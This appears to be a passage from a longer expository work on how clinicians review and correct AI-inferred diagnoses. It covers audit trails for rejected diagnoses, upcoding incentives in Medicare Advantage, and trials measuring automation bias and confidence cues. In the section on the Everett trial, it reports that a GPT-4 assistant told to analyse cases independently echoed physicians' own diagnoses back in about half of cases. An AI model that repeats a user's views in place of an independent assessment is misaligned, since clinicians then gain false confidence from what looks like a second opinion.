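When the invented patient's doctor rejects the inference of heart failure, the software should keep the inference and store its new status, the date and her name, so that other clinicians and programs can later interpret her decision correctly. If the software deleted the entry, it could infer heart failure again the next day, and nobody would know that a doctor had already considered it.

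Ceusters and Blaisure describe the controls in one record system. Clinicians could mark a problem as active, inactive, denied or resolved, or "transition" it into another problem, as when angina leads to a heart attack. They could not undo a change, only mark it as entered in error. By the study's counts, about 56% of these error marks were applied to problems already marked as resolved. Some clinicians may have meant that the patient never had the problem, and others that it had not gone away, but the record looks the same in both cases.

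### Seven actions

A clinician needs at least seven actions, and each should have a label that describes the patient, such as "never had this" or "had this, now over". The table shows how they apply to the patient with cirrhosis.

| Action | What the record keeps | Later alerts and advice | What other clinicians see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Heart failure as a diagnosis, with the doctor's name and the evidence she saw | Heart-failure advice and reminders start | "Heart failure", with her name and a note that software first inferred it |
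| Reject | The inference, marked "never had this", with any reason | Heart-failure advice stops, and the same evidence cannot restart it | Nothing on the main list, but a notice if they try to add heart failure |
| Change the detail | The old and new wording | The software reruns every rule that reads the entry | The new wording, with the old one in the history |
| Mark as resolved | The diagnosis, with an end date | Treatment reminders stop, but warnings based on past disease continue | Heart failure among past conditions |
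| Mark as uncertain | An open question, with a person responsible and a review date | Treatment advice waits, but drug warnings stay on | "Possible heart failure, echocardiogram due in June" |
| Add a missing condition | Cirrhosis with ascites, and the liver clinic's letter | Warnings about drugs to avoid in ascites start | A confirmed diagnosis with its source |
| Undo | The mistaken action and its reversal | The software restores the earlier advice | The list as it was, with both steps in the history |

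Her doctor should reject heart failure and add cirrhosis with ascites. Marking heart failure as resolved would also stop the advice, but later doctors would believe she once had the disease. Changing it to "mild heart failure" would leave the false diagnosis in place. A doctor who had not seen the liver clinic's letter could reasonably choose "uncertain". Clinicians seem comfortable with open questions on the list, since 96% of those surveyed by Holmes and colleagues would list chest pain that a full investigation had not explained.

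If a clinician confirms heart failure by accident, undoing it on her own screen may not be enough, because the diagnosis could already be in a referral letter. Cancelling a medicine presents a similar problem. For *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*, Slight, Berner and colleagues (2015) consulted 35 people from American health care organizations, government and universities. The group recommended sending cancellations to pharmacies, which was common in hospitals but not in outpatient care.

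The same people described how an empty or vague entry can mislead. For example, "not taking" could mean that a doctor stopped the drug or that the patient chose not to take it. A rejected diagnosis needs its own status, because a blank could mean that a doctor ruled out heart failure or that nobody considered it.

### Defaults, bulk confirmation and reasons

Software can treat an inference as accepted unless the clinician objects, or keep it labeled as inferred until she confirms or rejects it. Accepting by default makes the problem list more complete but records unread inferences as diagnoses. If 80% of inferences are right and a clinician closes the record without looking at ten of them, she adds two false diagnoses on average, under her own name. If the software requires confirmation, all ten stay labeled as inferred. They may keep that label for years because shared lists often go unmaintained,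 but the software can still use them for drug warnings.

A "confirm all" button has nearly the same effect as default acceptance. If a list has twelve inferences, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A doctor who confirms them together will therefore accept at least one false diagnosis almost half the time. A safer button would cover only conditions that no treatment or warning depends on, and skip anything a colleague has rejected. The record should also show which diagnoses a doctor confirmed in bulk.

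Showing only what has changed would reduce the need for such a button. Slight and colleagues mention a tool that showed a patient's pre-admission medicines next to the discharge list and highlighted the differences. The primary care doctor could then "verify" that a medicine was up to date, which helped other clinicians judge how much to trust the entry.

Requiring a reason for each rejection gives the next reader something to check. But if rejecting takes a typed sentence and confirming takes one click, the design pushes a hurried doctor toward confirming. If she has to choose from a menu, she may pick whichever reason is at the top. It would be easier for her to correct the evidence directly. She could select the furosemide entry and choose "prescribed for something else", which records her reason as part of the rejection. A compulsory reason is easier to justify when she overrules a colleague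 or turns off a safety warning.

### How long a rejection should last

A permanent rejection, as in the 2023 trial by Wright and colleagues, spares doctors repeated alerts, but a patient who doesn't have heart failure now may develop it later. In the database that Ceusters and Blaisure studied, clinicians marked problems as errors about 60,600 times and later changed that status only 41 times. Most of the marks were probably right, but few people are likely to have looked at them again.

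Reopening the question whenever new data arrive would be worse, because the software would infer heart failure again with every repeat prescription of furosemide. It should reopen the question only for evidence that the doctor has not already explained.

Suppose the software put the probability of heart failure at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that doctors at the practice reject 5% of true inferences and two-thirds of false ones, and confirm the rest. A rejection then multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.67, or 0.075, which lowers the probability to about 15%. Another furosemide prescription leaves the odds unchanged because the patient's ascites already explains it. An echocardiogram that shows a weakly pumping heart might multiply the odds by 20, which would raise the probability from 15% to 78%.

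The scan should therefore reopen the question, and the screen should show it beside the earlier rejection and its reason. If the doctor then confirms heart failure, the patient's ascites will still block the ACE inhibitor recommendation.

### Disagreements with colleagues and patients

Clinicians broadly agree that several people may add to the problem list. Holmes and colleagues surveyed about 100 clinicians at two Boston hospitals. Of these, 78% thought a lung specialist who diagnoses asthma should add it directly, and 94% would let nurse practitioners add problems. But only 23% thought a hospital nurse should add hemophilia after a patient mentioned it, while 61% wanted the nurse to recommend that a doctor add it.

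The survey did not cover who may overrule whom. If the latest edit always wins, a dermatologist who confirms a whole list with one click can reverse a rejection that the general practitioner made after reading the liver clinic's letter. Giving priority to specialists can fail too, because a cardiologist may never have seen that letter. A better arrangement would let any treating clinician dispute an entry, show both opinions with their reasons, and notify the first clinician. Until the dispute was settled, the system would withhold treatment advice based on the entry but keep drug warnings on. The general practitioner is probably the best person to settle disputes about most conditions.

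The patient may know better than any of them why she takes furosemide. Many of the people Slight and colleagues consulted valued patients' views on the list's accuracy. The group also worried that letting patients write on the same list as clinicians could cause confusion and damage the list's credibility. In the Boston survey, 76% of respondents would keep depression on the list of a patient who strongly disagreed with the diagnosis.

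A patient who disputes an entry could add a comment that every reader sees. The comment would also create a task for a named clinician to answer by a set date. A factual mistake, such as her mother's cancer recorded as her own, should then be removed quickly. If the patient and clinician can't agree, as may happen with depression, the entry can show both views.

### How a false inference becomes evidence for itself

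Software can exclude evidence that came from an earlier inference only if it can recognize that evidence, which becomes difficult once a diagnosis has spread. Suppose a temporary doctor confirms the false diagnosis of heart failure:

1. The record stores heart failure as a coded diagnosis.
2. The code appears on bills for later visits, and a hospital copies the diagnosis from a referral letter.
3. A year later, another program searches the record. It finds the furosemide, the raised peptide and several diagnoses of heart failure that seem to come from different places.
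4. It infers heart failure with more confidence than before, and the next doctor has more reason to agree.

If the second program also starts at 70% and treats the coded diagnosis as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 10, the probability rises to 96%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the patient's heart. At the practice's usual rates, a confirmation should multiply the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.9, which gives 87%. If the temporary doctor confirms everything he sees, true or false, his confirmation adds no information and the probability should stay at 70%.

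Ceusters and Blaisure are cautious about the problem list, but they argue that a listed diagnosis must reflect some real disorder unless somebody has marked it as erroneous or uncertain. They consider this enough for simple decision support. Their argument is less convincing when software proposes the entries and clinicians accept them in bulk.

To break the loop, each entry needs to carry its history:

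- the rule or model that produced the inference, and its version
- the original observations it used
- its current status, who set it, and whether they reviewed it individually or in bulk
- any new evidence the clinician added, such as a scan

The second program can then trace the coded diagnosis back to the furosemide and the peptide, which it has already counted, and give the code no extra weight. If somebody later rejects the heart failure diagnosis, the software can find the entries that came from it and flag them for correction. This works only if the history is sent with the diagnosis. Ceusters and Blaisure name oversimplified shared data formats as one source of distortion in the records they combine. A program that receives a diagnosis without its history should therefore assume that the diagnosis may be a copy.

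### Correcting one patient and changing the software

When a doctor rejects an inference, the rejection should take effect immediately for that patient, but it should not immediately change what the software infers about others. If many doctors reject an inference of heart failure because the furosemide was for ascites, the developers have good reason to revise the rule, for example by ignoring furosemide in patients with cirrhosis. They should test the new rule on other records before using it, since some patients with cirrhosis do have heart failure.

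Developers can also use corrections to train a model, but a rejection is a noisy label because it often does not mean that the diagnosis was wrong. A doctor may reject a true diagnosis because the condition has resolved, because the wording is too specific, or because she thinks a colleague should deal with it.

Suppose the software makes 300 inferences, of which 240 are true, and doctors respond at the rates above. They reject 40 of the 60 false inferences and 12 of the true ones, so 23% of the rejections are wrong. They also confirm 20 false inferences, and training on those confirmations would teach the model to repeat its mistakes.

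Unanswered alerts are a much worse source of labels. If doctors ignore half of the 300 inferences and the developers count silence as rejection, 126 of the 176 "rejected" inferences are true. Wright and colleagues had expected doctors to accept more of their alerts because the algorithms were accurate in early testing, so treating every unanswered alert as false would have been a mistake.

Corrections also contain little information about conditions the software missed, because doctors respond mainly to what is on the screen. They are more useful for choosing which records to examine. Reviewers who have not seen the software's answer can then label these records and a random sample of the rest.

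### When additions pay and removals do not

Financial incentives can bias the use of even a well-designed tool toward adding diagnoses rather than removing them. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people on Medicare, the American program mainly for those aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by each member's risk score, which adds up values for the member's diagnoses and characteristics such as age. If the base rate were $1,000 a month and heart failure added 0.3 to the score, the invented patient's false diagnosis would earn her insurer an extra $3,600 a year, which the insurer would lose if the diagnosis were removed.

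Insurers may review members' records to add diagnoses that doctors did not submit or delete ones submitted by mistake, and some use AI software to do it. *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns* (2019), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that 99.3% of these chart reviews added diagnoses and 0.7% deleted them. The additions raised payments for 2017 by an estimated $6.9 billion, and the deletions lowered them by $196.5 million. Medicare's rules contributed to the imbalance, because an insurer could add a diagnosis without linking it to a particular visit or service but could not delete one that way.

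A later report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage*, estimated that insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments or in chart reviews linked to them. Many of the assessments were done in members' homes. Twenty companies received 80% of the money, and congestive heart failure was among the conditions that stood out in their payments. The inspector general concluded that either the diagnoses were wrong or patients were not getting care for serious diseases.

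Some recent legal cases involve prompts that closely resemble inferred conditions. *Four Is A Trend*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, reports that Complete Health paid $14.1 million to settle allegations that its coders placed diagnoses in patients' records as "suggestions" before visits and that it pressured doctors to add them. A national insurer paid $117.7 million over a chart review program that allegedly added supported diagnoses but did not delete unsupported ones. Under the inspector general's February 2026 guidance, prompts to add diagnoses that raise payment are potentially fraudulent. The law firm argues that suggestions remain defensible if the record supports them and a clinician properly reviews them.

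Insurers reply that the diagnoses are real and that doctors under-record them. The incomplete problem lists described earlier make this believable. The inspector general's two reports did not establish that the diagnoses were false, and the 2019 report did not check them against medical records. UnitedHealth, which has been accused of inflating diagnoses through home visits, points to an external review. Parduhn (2026) reports in *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* that the review found medical records supported almost 97% of the diagnoses from those visits.

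The inspector general's audits found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Improper payments made up 5.7% of all Medicare Advantage payments in 2026, or $23.9 billion, but KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* cautions that this figure includes paperwork errors as well as any fraud.

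Both sides may be partly right. Under-recording would explain why insurers find so many diagnoses to add. But clinicians' records also contain false entries, so under-recording would not explain why 48% of the insurance contracts that gained from chart reviews in the 2019 report had deleted nothing.

For 2027 payments, Medicare will stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a visit or service, except for members who have just switched insurers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains the change in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). CMS could not match about 85% of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews submitted in 2023 to any recorded visit or service. Most commenters opposed the change, arguing that insurers would lose valid diagnoses that they could not link for technical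 reasons. CMS answered that insurers can still submit such diagnoses with a record of the service.

CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the change will lower payments by 1.53% on average, while the underlying trend in coding raises risk scores by 2.50%. The new rule in effect requires an evidence link, but it does not require insurers to search for diagnoses to delete. Health risk assessments and the chart reviews linked to them still count. In November 2026, CMS also proposed applying the error rate that auditors find in a sample of diagnoses to an insurer's whole contract, according to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). If the proposal becomes final, keeping unsupported diagnoses will cost insurers more.

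A hospital buying an editable list can check whether the software searches for unsupported diagnoses as thoroughly as for missing ones, and whether rejecting a diagnosis takes more clicks than confirming it. It can also compare monthly additions and removals, keep payment values off the clinician's screen, and pay clinicians for the review itself. In a separate study that Wright and colleagues describe, trainee doctors checked records to see whether patients had had their spleens removed, as an algorithm had inferred. They earned $1.45 for each record, whether or not they added a diagnosis, and this approach was at least twice as effective as an alert during a visit.

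## Getting clinicians to scrutinize rather than accept

Payment gives clinicians a reason to review a list, but a reviewer with time and full freedom to edit can still approve a mistake. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review an AI system's draft replies to 18 patient messages and edit them as needed before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the physicians, and only one physician corrected all four, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study.

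Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and 15 physicians did not correct it.

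Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent these drafts without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted edits would therefore overestimate how well the physicians had checked the drafts. The physicians' own impressions were also a poor guide, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

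Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less watchful. That is plausible, but the study had no group that wrote replies without the AI, and some physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. A physician who didn't know the current vaccination guidance could not have corrected an error about it, however watchful they were.

### Training in AI was not enough

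Training clinicians to distrust the software is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written cases. They could use conventional resources, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

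Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to recommendations without errors. For the other half, the team deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three graders, who did not know each physician's group, scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with partly wrong advice.

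These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Participants didn't have to use the advice, but about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect how much correct advice helped the comparison group. A physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right one alone. The trial shows that much over-reliance remained after the course, but it can't show whether the training reduced it, because every participant had taken it.

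### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows the clinician which outputs deserve more doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the advice, and the others also saw two cues.

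According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the cues were a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and a colored light next to each recommendation. The light's color depended on the average confidence that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) expressed in that recommendation. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

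Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The colored light seems more likely to have helped, since the accuracy figure was the same for every case and could not have shown physicians which ones were wrong. But the figure may have made physicians more careful in general.

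The light may work less well in practice. The team planted the errors, and a planted error is probably easier for other models to recognize than a model's own mistake. Also, three models that read the invented patient's record without the liver clinic's letter could all be confident in the same wrong diagnosis, heart failure.

The other reason is that wrong advice should be much rarer in a clinic. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong inferences and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 inferences are wrong, as in the vignettes, 400 of the 450 red lights (89%) are justified. If only 5% are wrong, 40 of 135 (30%) are justified. Doctors who find that most red lights are false alarms may stop checking them.

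Signals can also influence clinicians more than the numbers behind them do. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool estimated the probability of every finding and put a red triangle next to those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the tool's output from the start reported 20% of the findings with a probability of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%. The probabilities barely differ, so most of this jump probably came from the triangle. A green light next to a wrong diagnosis could influence clinicians just as much.

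### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing adds a step that clinicians must complete before accepting an output, whereas signals leave them free to accept it without thinking. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before language models, such as checklists, "time-outs" before a diagnosis, and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on an answer. With AI advice, designers can withhold the output until clinicians ask for it, make them wait while it loads, or require their own answer first.

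Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared cognitive forcing designs with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, but people did not perform best with the designs they trusted and preferred. A hospital that chooses a design by asking users which they like could therefore pick one that protects less against over-reliance.

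Forcing helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. People who dislike such effort gained less, though they may be the most likely to accept a wrong answer. The participants were members of the public, and clinicians may respond differently because they have established routines and know more about the task. Fogliato and colleagues add that forcing designs have improved decisions but have taken extra time.

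### Asking for the clinician's view first

Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the software's should protect them from anchoring on it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with the same veterinary radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings, then saw the output and could revise them.

Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often, on 89% of findings compared with 91%. For the findings that experts rarely dispute, the pattern depended on whether the AI was right:

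| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the AI's output from the start | 96% accurate | 62% accurate |
| Radiologist answered first | 94% accurate | 66% accurate |

Answering first made radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by four points when the AI was wrong and fell by two when it was right, so answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of the whole set. The calculation is rough, comes from a small study, and counts every error equally. If accepting a false diagnosis does much more harm than missing a true one, answering first can be worthwhile even when the AI is wrong less than a third of the time.

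Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI initially disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful than did radiologists who saw its output immediately, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not measurably lengthen the task, which took about 190 seconds per image in both groups. Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to take longer, and suggest that the radiologists who saw the output immediately may have spent more time considering it.

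Human doctors show a similar tendency to defer. Xu and colleagues gave an AI dermatology tool to nearly 800 people, including members of the public and primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the 2026 study, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. But they deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, especially with a written explanation.

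### A trial in which AI-first did better

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a rule that the preceding results might suggest, that the clinician should always go first. The trial recruited 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and nearly all in internal medicine. Each worked through up to six vignettes in an hour with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis.

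In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI and saw its suggested diagnoses and next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered with conventional resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and then pasted in the case and their answers. After reading the AI's response, they had to revise or keep each answer. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

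Two physicians graded every answer without knowing which group it came from. The AI-second group scored 75% with conventional resources and then 82% with the AI, though that improvement may be partly due to a second chance to think about the case. The AI-first group scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with the AI.

The three-point difference between AI-first and AI-second could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs confirmation, but these decisions are the most likely to affect a patient.

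The AI-first group was also slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688 for the AI-second group, but the difference was not significant. Six physicians in the AI-second group had not followed the procedure, for example by pasting in only the case. Without them, that group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was significant.

The result may be partly due to a flaw in the AI-second version. The AI had instructions to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but it had already received them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, in 48% of AI-second cases. The same comparison gave 3% in the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen the physician's answers. The AI also left out the table of agreements and disagreements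 in a tenth of AI-second cases.

If the software repeats a clinician's own ideas back to her, she has not had a real second opinion and may become more confident for no good reason. Developers can prevent this by having the software complete and store its analysis before it receives her answer. Instructing the software to ignore her answer is not enough. Nobody knows whether AI-first would still have done better than a version with this correction.

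The AI in this trial was also usually right, and the team did not plant any errors, so physicians who deferred to it tended to benefit. The same deference would have hurt them in Qazi's trials. Even so, among the physicians who answered first, scores on actionable decisions fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, rose in 52 and stayed the same in 83.

Whether clinicians should see the software's inference before or after making their own judgment probably depends on how accurate the software is and what information only the clinician has. Showing the inference first makes sense if the software reliably finds something that doctors often overlook, such as a rise in creatinine over several years. The doctor should go first when the answer depends on something outside the record, such as why she prescribed a drug.

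Physicians in this trial were much more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists. Fourteen in the AI-second group never asked the AI a further question, yet all fourteen changed something in their answers. The requirement to revise or keep each answer may have helped. The AI's critiques may have helped too, since the radiologists had seen only probabilities and triangles. But the physicians' answers also had many more parts they could improve.

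### Prompting for contrary evidence

Software can ask clinicians what would make its inference wrong, instead of asking them for a complete diagnosis. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prompt in a study of writing tasks with 214 online participants. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each of five tasks, and three of them contained errors. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a comparison group did neither.

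Participants who identified assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, a significant difference compared with the "what if" group but not with the group that had no prompt. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, associated the assumption questions with less accurate feedback than no prompt. Because the two analyses conflict, they only weakly support the prompts. Doing both exercises was no better than identifying assumptions alone. Participants also considered the "what if" questions more helpful, another sign that people's preferences are a poor guide to which prompts protect them from accepting errors.

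Clinical software has an advantage here because it can state the specific assumption to check. For the invented patient, it could display, "This assumes she takes furosemide for heart failure. Is there another reason?" The question will help only if the software has identified the right assumption. If the question is about the date of the peptide test instead, the clinician may check the date, find it correct and confirm the wrong diagnosis.

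Similarly, physicians in both groups of Everett's trial had to write down findings for and against each diagnosis. The two groups scored about the same on that part. Because everyone had to do it, the trial can't show whether the exercise prevented errors.

### Saving the extra effort for a few items

Suppose a list has twelve inferred conditions, and each forcing question takes 20 seconds to answer. Asking about all twelve would take four minutes, half of an eight-minute visit, while asking about only two would take 40 seconds. A designer can select those two by their expected harm and their effect on the recommendations, as described earlier.

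Fogliato's study suggests that experts already concentrate on dangerous findings. When the AI flagged a finding that required immediate care, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers think radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings and relied less on the flags. But they made this comparison after seeing their main results, and the radiologists knew the critical findings were serious. A general practitioner may not realize that an inferred diagnosis matters until the screen shows which drug depends on it.

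Highlighting two conditions may also make the other ten look safe. A question attached to a listed condition can't reveal one that the software missed, which was the problem in two of the four faulty drafts in Biro's simulation. Asking the clinician to name the patient's main conditions before she sees the list can reveal a missed condition, as long as she knows about it.

### The limits of written cases

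Everett and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses rather than proof of clinical benefit. A vignette gives the physician the history, examination and test results, which she would have to collect in practice. Vignettes may also be unusually easy for language models because the models have trained on many similar texts. In the invented patient's case, the most useful fact is in a letter from another clinic. A vignette study can test whether a busy doctor would find that letter only if the study includes a realistic record to search.

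Physicians in these trials also had ten minutes or more per case and knew their answers would be graded, which should have made them more careful than they would be in a crowded clinic. But they did not know the patients, and a doctor who has treated someone for years may recognize a false diagnosis immediately. These trials were simulations, but clinicians in Kenyan clinics have also adopted harmful AI advice during real visits.

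Volunteers for such studies may be unusually keen on AI. In Everett's trial, 91% of participants were already open to using it for complex clinical reasoning before they tried the system. The trial used a version of GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken. Better models strengthen the case for showing the AI's view first, though their rarer errors may be easier to miss.

### Design principles for the invented patient

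| Principle | Evidence | Setting | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal low confidence | Scores rose 7.6 points with two cues together (Qazi and colleagues) | 72 physicians, vignettes, half with planted errors | Probably a few seconds per item, plus any false alarms |
| Require thought before acceptance | Less over-reliance than with explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | Members of the public | Slower decisions, and users like it less |
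| Ask for the clinician's view first | 66% accurate instead of 62% when the AI was wrong, but 94% instead of 96% when it was right (Fogliato and colleagues) | 19 veterinary radiologists, X-rays | None measurable |
| Show accurate software's view first | 8.9 points higher on actionable decisions (Everett and colleagues) | 70 physicians, vignettes | Saved 57 to 92 seconds per case |
| Finish the software's analysis before it receives the clinician's | The AI included all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases after seeing them, and 3% otherwise (Everett and colleagues) | 58 cases from the same trial | None for the clinician |
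| Ask about a specific assumption | Less over-reliance than with "what if" questions, but not clearly less than with no prompt (Ghosh and colleagues) | 214 online participants, writing tasks | No measurable increase in workload |
| Reserve extra steps for a few items | Order mattered little for critical findings (Fogliato and colleagues) | 19 veterinary radiologists, X-rays | 40 seconds instead of four minutes in the example above |

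For the patient with cirrhosis, the software should complete its list before the visit. When her doctor opens the record, the software could first prompt the doctor to enter the patient's main long-term conditions. A doctor who knows her would type "cirrhosis with ascites" in a few seconds, which the software could then offer to add to the problem list. A temporary doctor might leave the box empty, so the design can't depend on this step alone.

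The screen would then show the list, with heart failure at the top because the ACE inhibitor recommendation depends on it. Inferences that are nearly certain and affect no treatment would need no question. To confirm heart failure, the doctor would have to say why the patient takes furosemide, with the liver clinic's letter open beside the question. If the software had not found the letter, she could answer "don't know", which would leave the diagnosis unconfirmed and the ACE inhibitor on hold. A colored light would add little here, because the models behind it could all have missed the same letter.

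None of these steps should delay urgent treatment. If a test shows that the patient's abdominal fluid is infected, the software should alert the doctor immediately, without asking any questions first.

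## Testing whether reviewers catch errors before clinical use

A design that worked in another team's experiment can fail with different software, records and doctors, so a hospital or developer has to test its own tool before patients depend on it. A sensible order is to write an answer key, measure the software against it, watch clinicians use a prototype, plant errors and count how many the clinicians catch, and then run the software on live data without showing anyone its output.

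### An answer key that does not come from the software

The answer key, which researchers call a reference standard, is the best available judgment of which conditions each test patient has. Reviewers should write it before they see the software's inferences, because starting from the software's list may lead them to overlook whatever it missed. They also need the whole record, including anything the software can't read, such as the liver clinic's letter. Otherwise they might make the same mistake as the software, and the software's mistake would be scored as correct.

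At least two clinicians should write the answer key used to test reviewers. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians independently judged 250 facts that software had flagged as missing from hospital summaries. They agreed that 71 of the omissions mattered and 109 did not, but disagreed on the other 70. If either clinician had written the key alone, those 70 answers would have reflected only one person's opinion. A third clinician can resolve such disagreements, and the key should allow "uncertain" when the record doesn't contain the answer.

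Existing notes are a poor substitute for an answer key written for the test. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Researchers often treat such notes as the right answer, but all 98 had at least one material discrepancy with their transcripts, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Many of the discrepancies were missing facts, some of which a concise note can reasonably leave out, so the counts may overstate the errors.

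The test should include some patients for whom the software inferred nothing. Otherwise the team can't count missed conditions or calculate sensitivity. A random sample will contain few patients with a rare disease, so the team may need to add known cases and report their results separately.

### The software by itself

The team can use the key to calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value for each condition. It should also run a language model several times per patient and check that corrections change the recommendations as they should.

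Reading records takes a long time, so many developers use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to check the first one's output. Fox and colleagues tested eight simple judges on pairs of consultation notes that were identical except for one known error in one of the notes. The judges scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

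Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their most sensitive version flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. The team has some interest in a better LLM judge because it uses one in its own production work. A hospital could use such a judge to suggest records for its reviewers to examine, but it should not replace the reviewers with one, since even this version missed most omissions.

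### Watching clinicians use a prototype

The next step is to sit beside a few clinicians while they use the tool. Using the invented patient's list, an observer might ask a doctor to find out why the software inferred heart failure, reject that diagnosis, add cirrhosis and then undo the last action. If the doctor opens the wrong menu, or thinks "resolved" means "never had this", the designers can fix the screen before testing it with a larger group.

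Google and the health record company MEDITECH worked this way on a tool that searches and summarizes patients' records. Vardoulakis (2025), in *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings*, describes the tool's introduction at a medical center in Wisconsin. The team first observed 21 staff members at work, then gave users 12 tasks to complete with the tool. It stopped after three users because they had succeeded at most of the tasks. Three users may be enough to find a confusing menu, but they are too few to measure how often doctors will accept a false diagnosis.

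In a survey four weeks after launch, 86% of respondents were satisfied with the tool and 91% said it felt faster than the old system. Only 19 people answered the satisfaction question both before and after launch; 2 were satisfied with the old system and 15 with the new one. Google paid for the study, which did not measure how long tasks took or whether clinicians made fewer mistakes. After three months, 93% of the staff with access had opened the tool, but they had run only about 25 searches each.

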